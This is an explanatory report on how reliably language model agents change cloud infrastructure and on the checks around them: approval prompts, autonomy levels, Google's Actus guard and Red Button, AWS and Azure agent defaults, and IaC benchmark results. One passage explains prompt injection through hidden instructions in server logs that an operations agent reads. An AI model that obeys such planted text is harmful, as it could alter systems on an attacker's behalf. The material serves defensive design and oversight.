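# Language model agents that change IT infrastructure: how reliable they are and what human review catches

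## How infrastructure is changed, and where a person can step in

IT infrastructure is what software needs to run, including servers, the networks between them, the databases and disks that hold data, and the permissions that control who can access or change any of these. Most organisations rent much of it from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer who wants to add a server, open a network port or delete a database sends a request to the provider's interface, and the provider carries it out within seconds or minutes, even if the request is a mistake.

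Language model agents now send some of these requests. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a shell (a text window for typing commands) or a cloud provider's interface and reading the results. Agents write infrastructure files, change settings on live systems and repair outages, often with a person approving each step. How much protection that person gives depends a good deal on what they see, when they see it, and how much anyone can still undo afterwards.

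### Edit, plan, review, apply

Many teams make planned changes through infrastructure as code. They describe the servers, networks, permissions and storage they want in files, and a tool creates or alters them to match. One widely used tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. When an engineer writes a block of text stating that a database of a certain size should exist, Terraform calls the cloud provider and creates it. Each such object is called a resource. Terraform also keeps a state file, which links each block to the real object it describes.

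HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides a change into writing configuration files, planning and applying. The plan lists what Terraform will create, alter or destroy. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform produces the plan by reading the current condition of the real objects, comparing the configuration files with its record, and proposing the actions that would make the objects match the files. Planning changes none of these objects. An engineer working alone then runs the apply command, which prints the plan again and waits for the engineer to type "yes".

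Teams add a review, in which colleagues read a change before anyone merges it. The engineer edits a separate copy of the files and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared files. Reviewers see the edited lines alongside a plan that the author or an automated build system has posted. HashiCorp suggests that they ask whether the plan achieves what the author intended and whether the team wants the change now or in a maintenance window.

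The plan that reviewers approve on a pull request may differ from the one Terraform finally carries out if another change is merged first or somebody alters the system by hand in the meantime. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to check the final plan after merging.

Many teams use automatic safeguards alongside human review. A policy check blocks proposed changes that break a rule, such as a ban on public databases. A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it only if measurements show that the system is still healthy.

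### Changes to a running system

When a service fails at night, the engineer on call usually works directly on the live system instead of opening a pull request. The action that restores the service is called a remediation. It may be a restart, a changed setting, or a rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. Often there is no plan to read and nobody else checks the command, which takes effect as soon as the engineer enters it.

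An emergency fix made outside Terraform can leave the configuration files out of date. A normal Terraform plan proposes whatever changes would make the real objects match the files, so the next routine apply may reverse a fix that nobody added to them. HashiCorp's "refresh-only" mode updates Terraform's record to match the altered objects, but somebody still has to correct the files.

Most tests of agents on live systems use Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. The applications run in containers, which package a program with whatever it needs. An operator declares what should run and in how many copies, and Kubernetes places the containers, routes traffic to them, watches for failures and, in the words of Microsoft Azure, "keeps them in the state you describe".

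### The agent's loop

An agent handles an outage much as an on-call engineer does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to some interface, and a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the result. The loop repeats until the task ends.

Suppose a shop's checkout service starts failing at 14:10. The agent receives the alert, gets error rates from the monitoring system and reads the service's recent logs. The logs show refused connections to the database, and the deployment history shows a new release at 14:02. The model's diagnosis is that the new release has the wrong database address. Restarting the service would leave the wrong address in place, and the agent could correct the setting only if it had the right address. Rolling back to the previous release doesn't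 require the address, so the agent runs the rollback command. It then checks the error rate, waits, and checks again before it closes the incident or returns to the logs.

Each step can fail. The logs may not contain the cause, and the release at 14:02 may be a coincidence. Even if the diagnosis is right, the agent may run the command on the wrong cluster. If it checks the result after ten seconds, it may report a recovery that lasts only a minute.

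The same steps appear in older work on aircraft and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Verification is a second round of acquiring and analysing. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a company may let an agent read every log and diagnose problems without being asked, and have it suggest a remedy, but leave an engineer to run the command.

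### A renamed database

Suppose a Terraform file declares a database under the label `main`. An engineer, or an agent told to tidy the files, changes the label to `orders` because the database holds orders. The edit changes one word and leaves the database's declared size, password and AWS name as they were.

Terraform finds the real database through its address in the files, `aws_db_instance.main`. After the edit, the record still contains an object at that address but the files no longer do, while the files contain a block at `aws_db_instance.orders` that matches nothing in the record. By default, as HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains, Terraform treats the change as an instruction to destroy the old object and create a new one. Cut down to the lines that matter, the plan looks like this:

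```
# aws_db_instance.main will be destroyed
# (because aws_db_instance.main is not in configuration)
# aws_db_instance.orders will be created

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would have the right settings and no orders in it.

A reviewer has to notice the last number in the summary line, which counts the resources to be destroyed. A rename should destroy nothing, so any number other than zero means that Terraform is about to do something the author did not intend. The reviewer then has to find out which resource will be destroyed, since the summary counts a disposable test server and a database full of customers' orders alike. The plan names the resource, but a real plan surrounds the name with dozens of lines of attributes, and the edited file contains only one changed word. Larger edits are harder to review. HashiCorp's *Use configuration to move resources*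 reorganises a small demonstration system and gets a plan that ends "4 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy". A reviewer who expects a few replacements in such a plan must read down the list to see whether a database is among them.

The safe version of the edit adds three lines of substance:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
}
```

Terraform now looks for an existing object at the old address and records it under the new one before drawing up the plan. The output lists the database as moved, and the summary becomes "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". In HashiCorp's demonstration, the same method cut the number of destroyed resources from four to none.

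Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting does not stop a rename from destroying a resource. The setting normally makes Terraform reject any plan to destroy the resource, but it must be in the resource's own block. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that it gives no protection once someone removes that block, and a rename removes the block at the old address. Protection on the provider's side is more reliable. AWS will not delete a database while its "deletion protection" is on, and AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* lists this as the default for databases that engineers create through its web console.

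Engineers have also made this mistake without agents. In *A Terraform Rename That Deleted Production Data Taught Me About Lifecycle Management*, Veluchamy recounts renaming a few blocks for readability during a clean-up and losing a volume of business data. The apply command prints its plan and waits for a "yes" unless someone has switched the prompt off, so the destroy line was presumably on the screen. This is one person's account and doesn't show how common the accident is. The British Ministry of Justice has a recovery procedure for a similar accident, *RDS Data Loss Recovery*, which covers the case in which someone deletes a single parameter from the file of a previously restored database, causing Terraform to delete the database and create a blank one.

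Whether the data can be recovered depends on choices made before the accident. AWS can take a final snapshot, a complete copy, when it deletes a database, and the Ministry's procedure works only if nobody has told Terraform to skip that snapshot. AWS can also retain its automated backups, but unless the owner chooses this, it deletes those in the same region along with the database. AWS says its support staff may be able to recover an unintentionally deleted database for up to six days. Even with a good snapshot, the shop has no order history until the restore finishes, and someone has to merge in any purchases made in the meantime.

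### Where a person can step in

A person could have stopped that rename, or repaired it, at several moments.

A person can first step in before the agent starts, when an administrator sets its permissions. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete databases, AWS blocks the deletion even if someone later approves it. Bounded autonomy means letting an agent act without approval within limits enforced by permissions and automatic checks.

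While an agent works, an approval prompt can pause it until a person allows or refuses one action. Ji and colleagues describe a range of approval modes in current tools, from confirming every action, to automatically approving low-risk edits, to no confirmation at all. The prompt may show too little for a person to judge the action. For the renamed database, it might contain only the command `terraform apply`, which is the same whether the plan destroys nothing or everything. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention to warnings or requests that are frequent and mostly harmless, makes this problem worse. So does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

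A pull request shows the reviewer more, including the edited lines and the plan, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. But it covers only the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate checks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the agent submits. A team that carefully reviews every pull request may therefore have checked none of the commands the agent ran.

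People can also watch a change as it happens and interrupt it. HashiCorp describes teams sharing a screen or gathering around the build log during a risky apply. This suits slow or staged changes, but an interruption comes too late for a database deletion, because AWS already has the request by the time the deletion appears in the log.

The last option is to undo the change. Rolling back a software release may take one command, but restoring a database requires a surviving copy, and a leaked password can't be made secret again. The amount of damage to repair depends on the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users a wrong change can harm.

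Developers seem to want more than the approval prompt. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy. More than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, meaning that their permissions are limited, people can watch what they do, and their changes can be undone. The respondents came from LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey platform, so they do not represent developers in general.

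For decades, researchers have used scales to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For language model agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each defined by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, as when an engineer asks what a log entry means. A collaborator plans and works with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant answers the agent's questions, such as "is anything still using this database?", while the agent leads the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or before it takes a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency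 off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is what the agent's tools enable it to do. Permissions affect agency. An agent that may restart any web server at any hour without asking, but can do nothing else, has high autonomy and little agency, so its grade on the five-level scale would by itself make it look more dangerous than it is. The scale also doesn't cover undoing a change, since its levels describe what the user does while the agent works. The levels can be hard to apply in practice. Wu and colleagues tried them in a pilot of their survey, but switched to a plain five-point scale because participants struggled to interpret them.

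Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. The renamed database raises both problems. The change is a one-word edit that looks routine, so an agent might not ask about it, and a person might approve it without checking.

### How often wrong, and how often stopped

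The danger from a supervised agent depends on two quantities that are easy to run together: how often the agent proposes a wrong change, and how often someone or something stops it. Call the first the error rate, *e*. The second is the detection rate, *d*, the share of wrong changes that a reviewer or an automatic check stops. Out of *n* proposed changes, the number of wrong ones that reach the live system is

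*n* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 changes and 4% of them are wrong. If reviewers stop half of the wrong changes, 20 get through, the same number as with an unreviewed agent that is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers also stop some sound changes, and the share they stop is the false rejection rate. At a rate of 5%, they would hold up 48 of the 960 sound changes to catch 20 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the blast radius of those 20.

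Keeping these quantities separate also prevents an unfair comparison. Engineering teams often track their change failure rate, the share of changes to production that cause a fault needing repair or rollback. People's changes have usually been reviewed before they count towards this rate, so it corresponds roughly to *e* × (1 − *d*). An agent's failure rate on a test it takes without human review corresponds to *e*. Comparing the two rates directly makes the agent look worse relative to people than it is, because reviewers have already caught some of the people's errors.

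A detection rate for one kind of mistake does not apply to another. A reviewer may always catch a database open to the public internet, because the line that exposes it is in the edited file. The same reviewer may still approve a damaging database rename, because the file looks harmless and the only warning is in the plan.

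## Three views of how much an agent should do alone

Engineers who run live services disagree about how much an agent should do without a person. Some would let it investigate an outage and suggest a fix, but not change anything. Others would let it make the change once a person has approved it. A third group favours bounded autonomy, in which the agent makes changes within set limits without approval for each one. Few organisations take the same position on every system they run. Google's engineers, for instance, argue for autonomous agents but also supply some of the best evidence for read-only ones.

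### Investigate and propose, but change nothing

An agent that can only read logs and settings can't delete a database, even if its diagnosis is wrong. AWS built DevOps Agent, which investigates outages in customers' cloud accounts, on this principle. According to AWS's security documentation, the agent's tools can open tickets and support cases but can't alter any resource, and the agent stays within its own internal limits even if a customer gives it broader permissions. AWS also advises customers who set custom permissions to grant only read access.

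One of AWS's reasons is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will later read. An operations agent reads a lot of text that outsiders can influence, such as web server logs, which often record whatever address a visitor typed. If the agent has no means of changing the infrastructure, a malicious instruction in a log can't make the agent change it, even if the model fails to spot the attack.

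Ordinary mistakes are another reason for the same design. An engineer writing on DZone, a site for programmers, built an agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of using software engineering to keep live services running. In tests on simulated services with deliberate faults, the engineer watched the agent be "confidently wrong". The engineer argues that a bad suggestion in a chat window is an inconvenience, but a bad action in production can cause an outage, delete data or make recovery harder. Designers should therefore decide what an agent is allowed to do before asking how much they can automate.

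People who favour read-only agents also argue that an agent can save time mainly by speeding up diagnosis. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google tool called Incident Hypothesis, which reads monitoring data, logs, written procedures and records of similar incidents, then gives the engineer on call one likely cause and some steps for checking it. In an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the tool, Google found that it cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. Mean time to mitigate is the average time it takes to stop an incident's harm, which can happen well before a permanent repair.

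Google's Investigation Dashboards go further by gathering the evidence relevant to an incident and drawing on more than a hundred specialised checks that run in parallel. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the mean time to mitigate fell by roughly 44% for incidents the dashboards support. They don't describe a comparison group. Engineers can also launch fixes from the dashboards, so some of the gain may come from quicker action. Still, in both cases a person remained in charge of the fix, and the service came back sooner.

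A read-only agent can still mislead the person who reads its report. Google's AI Alert tool shows one way to limit this: it is designed to favour facts the engineer can verify over speculation about causes. The tool has about two minutes before an alert reaches the engineer to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and it attaches what it finds with links to the original data.

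### A person approves each change

Under the approval view, the agent may prepare a change but may carry it out only after a person has approved that change. The engineer no longer has to copy commands from a report into a shell, which is slow and introduces mistakes.

Part of the case for human approval is accountability. When a change takes down a payment system, customers and managers will want to know who decided to make it, and naming the agent doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the decision. AWS added approved changes to DevOps Agent on August 25, 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent's audit log traces every approval and action to the operator who approved it. Takayama (2026), who tested the feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, reports that the agent refuses to delete instances, storage buckets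 or database tables even after an operator approves. AWS's reason is that operators should perform deletions themselves, with their own credentials.

Another part is knowledge that never reaches the telemetry, the measurements and logs that a system produces about itself. Suppose an agent finds four servers that have been idle for a month and proposes to remove them. The engineer who gets the request knows that the company rented them for a sale starting on Friday, but the servers' logs contain no record of the sale. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar problem with automatic alarms, where a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure because the measurements don't show what users are trying to do. AWS now lets people send messages to an investigation while it runs, partly so that they can supply information the agent lacks. An approval prompt gives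 them one more chance to do so, just before the change takes effect.

Many organisations also don't let the author of a change approve it, a rule auditors call separation of duties. The rule makes fraud harder, since two people have to take part, and it brings in a reader who doesn't share the author's assumptions. An agent that both writes and applies a change would bypass the rule. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* shows how Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's counterpart to DevOps Agent, can follow it. In its example, the agent drafts a plan for fixing a configuration but can't carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role has reviewed and approved it.

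An approval prompt alone doesn't guarantee that a second person approves a change. If an engineer tells an agent to make a change and then presses the approve button, that engineer has both requested and approved it. Takayama did this when testing DevOps Agent, which is reasonable in a demonstration account but wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires a second person. A company with such a rule has to decide whether the author of the change is the agent or the engineer who instructed it.

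Amazon's retail arm moved towards this view in March 2026, when it introduced a sign-off rule for changes. Some engineers who want agents to do more alone also accept human approval for the most dangerous actions. Sanchit Mehta, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, argues for autonomy in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), but still says humans should review changes that are irreversible and have serious consequences.

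### Act alone within enforced limits

Supporters of bounded autonomy say that human approval can't keep up with agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that engineering organisations are aiming to produce up to four times as many code changes, with AI planning, writing, reviewing and submitting them. They argue that people can't review that many changes line by line, and that teams that try will end up with tired reviewers who approve changes without properly checking them.

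Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 30 changes a week, or five hours in all. With four times as many changes, the same care would take 20 hours. If the reviewer still has only five hours, each change gets two and a half minutes. Even if reviewers still stopped half of the wrong changes, four times as many wrong changes would reach production, assuming the share of changes that are wrong stays the same. To keep that number the same, reviewers would have to stop 87.5% of the wrong changes instead of 50%, with a quarter of the time for each change.

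The other objection to requiring human approval is delay. If an agent finds the cause of an outage at 3 a.m. but has to wait for somebody to wake up and approve the fix, users go without the service in the meantime. Mehta's article adds that people still have much of the work to do under an approval system. Microsoft's engineers argue that a person who must consent to every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time", through a different interface.

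Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google would still have people review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes any code, set limits on what agents may do, and maintain the data that Google uses to test them. They also want one agent to write the code and another to define its tests, so that the first agent's mistakes don't carry over into the tests. They argue that trying to preserve low-level manual intervention skills that don't scale is counterproductive, and that engineers should move to designing the safety system.

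### Google's stages and safeguards

Google grades its operations agents by which parts of an incident they handle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the fix | Handles incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
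| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

L1 corresponds to the read-only view and L2 to the approval view. Google, however, treats L2 as a stage that an agent passes through while engineers gain confidence in the safeguards, and returns to if a safety check fails. At L3 the agent acts alone only in specific, well-defined situations. An agent at L4 would manage a whole incident, trying another remedy if one failed and rolling back any that made things worse.

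To reach L3, an agent must show a sustained, statistically significant success rate on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer. Google tests agents every night on recent incidents. To get credit for its final answer, an agent must give the exact parameters of the fix, such as which program to roll back and to which version, rather than just suggest "rollback". When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system proposes a description of the fix for the test data, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it.

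The limits lie outside the model. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and gets permissions only when it needs them. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that keeps repeating an action. Any tool an agent uses must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without performing it, much as a Terraform plan does.

One example is the action Google calls draining a cell, which removes a group of machines from the system that distributes traffic. On a quiet night this may safely move users off faulty machines, but during a regional peak the remaining machines may not have room for the extra load. An agent can't drain a cell itself. It sends a request to a control system called Actus, which performs a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress. A fixed check, the same for people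 and agents, confirms that there is enough spare capacity. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus turns an L3 request into an L2 request and sends it to an engineer for approval. After an action, Actus keeps checking whether the fix worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' actions at once or withdraws L3 permissions everywhere.

Google uses these controls with an agent called AI Operator, which responds first to some production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel and selects a fix. A person must approve the fix for critical operations, but the agent applies it alone for minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. If it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

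Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe in detail how to restrain an agent, but they give much less evidence of how well the restrained agent performs. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often it was right. They show one case in which it diagnosed and fixed the problem, and another in which it misdiagnosed the problem and didn't fix it. A second model criticised the failed attempt and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. The reductions of 10% and 44% in mitigation time come from tools that help people investigate, so these figures don't measure what autonomous action adds.

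*AI in SRE* warns that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a person's, and that rapid change makes rollback less dependable. If dozens of other changes have followed a faulty one, going back to the last good version may also remove security fixes. The paper favors switches that turn off a single feature, or small patches written by AI, over rollback. In a shorter article with the same title, Malesevic and Heiser, two of the paper's four authors, add that agents need well-defined backup options and that there is no need to replace conventional automation that already works with an agent.

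### Controls the agent cannot change

Mehta's article draws on a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production and reaches a similar position. Microsoft's engineers assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of an attack or through its own error. Written instructions can't guarantee what it will do, so they want to enforce its limits somewhere it can't reach. They compare this with how companies treat operators, who don't get unlimited access in return for a promise to be careful.

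Changes such as restarting a server or adding capacity are hard to classify because they may be routine or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Microsoft's engineers argue that a rule can't classify them from the command alone. They are building a separate guard that scores each proposed action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. The guard would allow a restart of an unresponsive test machine, but it would hold the same command for a person if it targeted a critical database or relied on a check that never finished. The engineers describe the guard as the least settled part of their design.

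AWS is trying to replace some approvals with mathematical proof. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview on December 1, 2026. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses automated reasoning, which proves or disproves statements by logic, to verify that an agent will follow them. Testing examines one scenario at a time and can't cover the thousands of unusual tasks an agent may perform in a day. AWS argues that a proof covers all of them, so a company needs to verify each rule only once. Wheatley writes that companies now keep people in the loop because they fear leaked data and deleted databases, but many users feel that constantly waiting for approval defeats the purpose of automation.

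### What AWS and Microsoft allow by default

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that can change production, but they set different defaults.

By default, DevOps Agent (AWS Ops Agent in the newest entries of AWS's *Document history*) can read resources but can't create or modify them. Takayama had to give the agent a role with the necessary permissions in the AWS account and switch on agent actions in the settings before it could make changes. Every change still needs approval.

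The ready-made version of the role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits almost every action on every resource except in services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. The role sets the most that the agent can be allowed to do. Each change must also be on a list of operations that AWS maintains, and an operator must approve it. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. AWS's own prohibitions, such as the one on deletion, also apply.

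Takayama's test shows that the list limits what the agent can fix. In one trial, a missing firewall rule had cut off a database. The agent worked out how to restore the rule but couldn't do it because AWS's list didn't include that operation. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. Since December 2, AWS's documentation has also covered running a plan one stage at a time and rolling back its changes.

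Azure SRE Agent has two main modes. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for an Administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode it acts and then reports what it did. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review, but scheduled tasks and incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of alert, default to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own.

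Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. It suggests Autonomous mode for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. A team that keeps the default mode in a plan for production incidents would therefore give the agent more autonomy than Microsoft advises. Mehta's article describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can read on its own, needs approval for every write and can't delete anything. That doesn't match the documented defaults, so a customer would do well to check the mode of each plan.

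Permissions also limit what the agent can do alone. Microsoft says that an agent whose own account has read-only access must ask an Administrator to authorise a fix, even when it is responding to an incident autonomously. In Review mode, the agent asks for approval of operations on Azure infrastructure, including Kubernetes commands, but can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without asking. Customers can add rules for those actions tool by tool.

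Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of change they always approve. Consistent approval is good evidence that the agent is reliable only if the people approving would have noticed a bad proposal.

### Where the views part

Much of this dispute depends on things people can measure, starting with how often agents are wrong. If an agent's fixes are nearly always right, keeping it read-only prolongs outages for little benefit. If a tenth of its fixes are harmful, few companies would want it to act without approval on anything they can't easily restore. The error rate may also differ by task, so an agent might be reliable enough to restart web servers but not to rewrite network rules.

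An agent's error rate is hard to interpret without comparing it to the error rate of people doing the same work. If an agent has read-only access, a person has to carry out the fixes it proposes, and that person can mistype a command or choose the wrong cluster. Withholding write access makes a service safer only if people make fewer or less damaging mistakes than the agent would.

The approval view depends most on how many wrong changes reviewers catch. Accountability and separation of duties may justify requiring approval regardless of what reviewers catch, but approval prevents outages only when a reviewer stops a wrong change. Google's engineers predict that reviewers will catch less as the volume of changes grows. If they are right, adding approval prompts could make each one less protective. Their main argument against approval is much weaker if reviewers stay attentive or if agents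 ask only about a few important changes.

Bounded autonomy needs automatic checks that stop the errors a reviewer would have stopped, or at least keep them small and reversible. A rule can verify spare capacity more reliably than a tired engineer can. But it won't stop an agent from removing the four idle servers rented for Friday's sale unless someone has recorded the sale in data that the rule checks.

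## How often agents write correct infrastructure code

An agent's error rate depends on which checks its infrastructure code has to pass. The most basic check is whether a tool such as Terraform can parse the file. A stricter one is whether Terraform can produce a valid plan, which requires that every setting exists and that Terraform can work out what to create or change. Code that passes both checks may still fail to deploy, for example because AWS doesn't offer the chosen type of server in that region. Code that deploys may not do what the user asked, or may do it insecurely.

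Suppose an engineer asks an agent to let a shop's web servers reach the orders database, which listens on port 5432. The agent adds this rule:

```
resource "aws_security_group_rule" "orders_db" {
  type              = "ingress"
  protocol          = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_blocks       = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.orders_db.id
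}
```

Terraform parses, plans and deploys the rule without an error. The web servers can now reach the database, so a test of whether the shop works would pass. But `0.0.0.0/0` covers every address on the internet, so if the database has a public address, anybody can try to guess its password. The engineer wanted something like `10.0.0.0/16`, the shop's private network.

Errors at the lower levels do less harm. Terraform rejects a file that doesn't parse or plan, so nothing in the cloud changes and the agent can try again. Most of the wrong changes a reviewer has to catch have already produced a valid plan. A model that fails half its tasks because it misnames settings may therefore be less dangerous than one that always produces a valid plan but makes the wrong change a tenth of the time.

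### A benchmark with broken answers

Much of the evidence comes from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark of 458 AWS infrastructure tasks. Each task has a request in plain English, a reference answer in Terraform, and rules that check whether a model's code matches the request. GPT-4 got 19.36% of the tasks right on its first attempt (Jouini, 2026, *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*), compared with 86.6% on a test of ordinary Python programming.

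Part of that gap came from flaws in the benchmark. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested IaC-Eval's reference answers and found that only 59% produced a valid plan. The rest had syntax errors, missing files or outdated settings. In 117 of the 458 tasks, the rules for checking whether an answer met the request contained mistakes or required details from the reference answer that a correct answer doesn't need.

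A broken reference answer may mean that the task is impossible, for example because it depends on a missing file. It doesn't lower a model's score directly, because the rules grade the model's code without comparing it to the reference line by line. If every task with a broken reference were impossible, the highest possible score would be 59%, and the fifth of all tasks that GPT-4 solved would be about a third of the solvable ones. The real distortion is probably smaller, since a model can avoid a syntax error that the reference contains. Overly strict rules also lower scores by failing correct answers.

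Nekrasov and colleagues repaired the answers and rules, then tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Jouini made a separate repaired version, cut it to 186 tasks, updated it for current Terraform, and tested the newer GPT-5.4 as well. In the results below, each model had one attempt and no documentation.

| Share of tasks in which the code | GPT-4o, 458 tasks (Nekrasov and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 186 tasks (Jouini) | GPT-5.4, 186 tasks (Jouini) |
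|---|---|---|---|
| uses only valid settings | not given | 59.1% | 84.9% |
| also produces a valid plan | 37.1% | 51.1% | 77.4% |
| also matches the request | 27.1% | 41.4% | 62.4% |

GPT-4o's final score differs by 14 points between the two versions, so a score on one is weak evidence of performance on the other. In Jouini's version, the newer model is clearly better at every level.

GPT-5.4 produced valid plans for 144 tasks, but 28 of those plans (19%) didn't match the request. The error rate a reviewer would face is probably lower, though 19% is a closer estimate than the overall failure rate. In another experiment, Jouini gave GPT-4o documentation and up to three retries. Fourteen of the resulting answers planned correctly but broke the rules for matching the request. Those rules required particular labels that the requests never mentioned, such as a storage bucket called "example".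 When GPT-4o could read the rules, 11 of the 14 passed. Jouini traced the other three failures to faults in the benchmark, so by that account none of the 14 was a clear mistake about infrastructure. Jouini didn't repeat the experiment with GPT-5.4.

### Settings that never existed

Nekrasov and colleagues also classified the 774 errors in the 288 files GPT-4o wrote that failed to plan. Of these errors, 94.5% violated the schema, the list of resources and settings that the AWS add-on for Terraform accepts. Another 4% were problems such as a missing file, and only 1.5% were syntax errors.

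A second classification sorts the errors by what the model got wrong. The model used something false in 65% of the errors, usually a setting or resource that doesn't exist, and left out something necessary in 26.5%. Most of the rest were inconsistencies between parts of a file, such as two settings that conflict.

Nekrasov and colleagues searched the change history of AWS's add-on and found that 95% of the unsupported settings had never existed, so outdated training data can't explain most of them. GPT-4o had made up plausible-looking names. This suggests that giving the model the documentation could be a simple remedy.

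Adding relevant passages from the Terraform documentation to each request raised the share of valid plans from 37% to 70%. The best-scoring version used a structured map of resources and their settings, with descriptions written by a language model, and reached 83%. The share of tasks that passed every check rose from 27.1% to 62.6%.

Documentation did much less to make valid code match the request. Among files with a valid plan, the share that matched rose only from 72.9% to 75.3%. Because many more files now had a valid plan, the agent produced many more correct files, but the number of valid but wrong plans that a reviewer would have had to catch also roughly doubled, from 46 to 94 out of 457 files.

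When GPT-4o's plan was valid but wrong, the model had most often chosen the wrong kind of resource or left one out. One request was for a "serverless" cluster for Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, and the model wrote code for an ordinary cluster. But the request also specified three broker nodes, the servers that handle the messages, and AWS manages those itself in a serverless cluster. An engineer would probably have asked which kind of cluster the user wanted, but the model couldn't ask questions in this benchmark.

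### Edits to an existing codebase

IaC-Eval tasks start from a blank file, but engineers mostly change existing code. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) has 100 editing tasks built from 34 codebases. The code uses AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets engineers describe infrastructure in a language such as Python and turns the program into a template of resources for AWS to create.

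For each task, the researchers removed a block from a working codebase and wrote an instruction for replacing it. They graded the result with unit tests, small programs that check whether the template has the right resources, permissions and connections. A language model drafted many of the tasks, and engineers reviewed and corrected them. The model under test could read the whole codebase, which averaged ten files and 30,000 characters.

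Tarasova and colleagues gave 20 models one attempt at each task. These were some of the results:

| Model | Tasks that passed every unit test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% |

Many failed answers were partly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 53% of the individual tests. As with GPT-4o's Terraform files, a large share of the errors were misnamed or misused settings, which would have made the code fail before it reached AWS.

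Models did much better on a second attempt, when they had the full error messages from the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 reached 65% when it also had AWS documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that these messages often contained the exact value a test expected, so a model could copy the answer without understanding the fault. In practice, an agent would see errors about invalid settings but would not be given the correct template. Its success rate on a second attempt would therefore be somewhere between the two sets of scores.

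### What failed deployments teach

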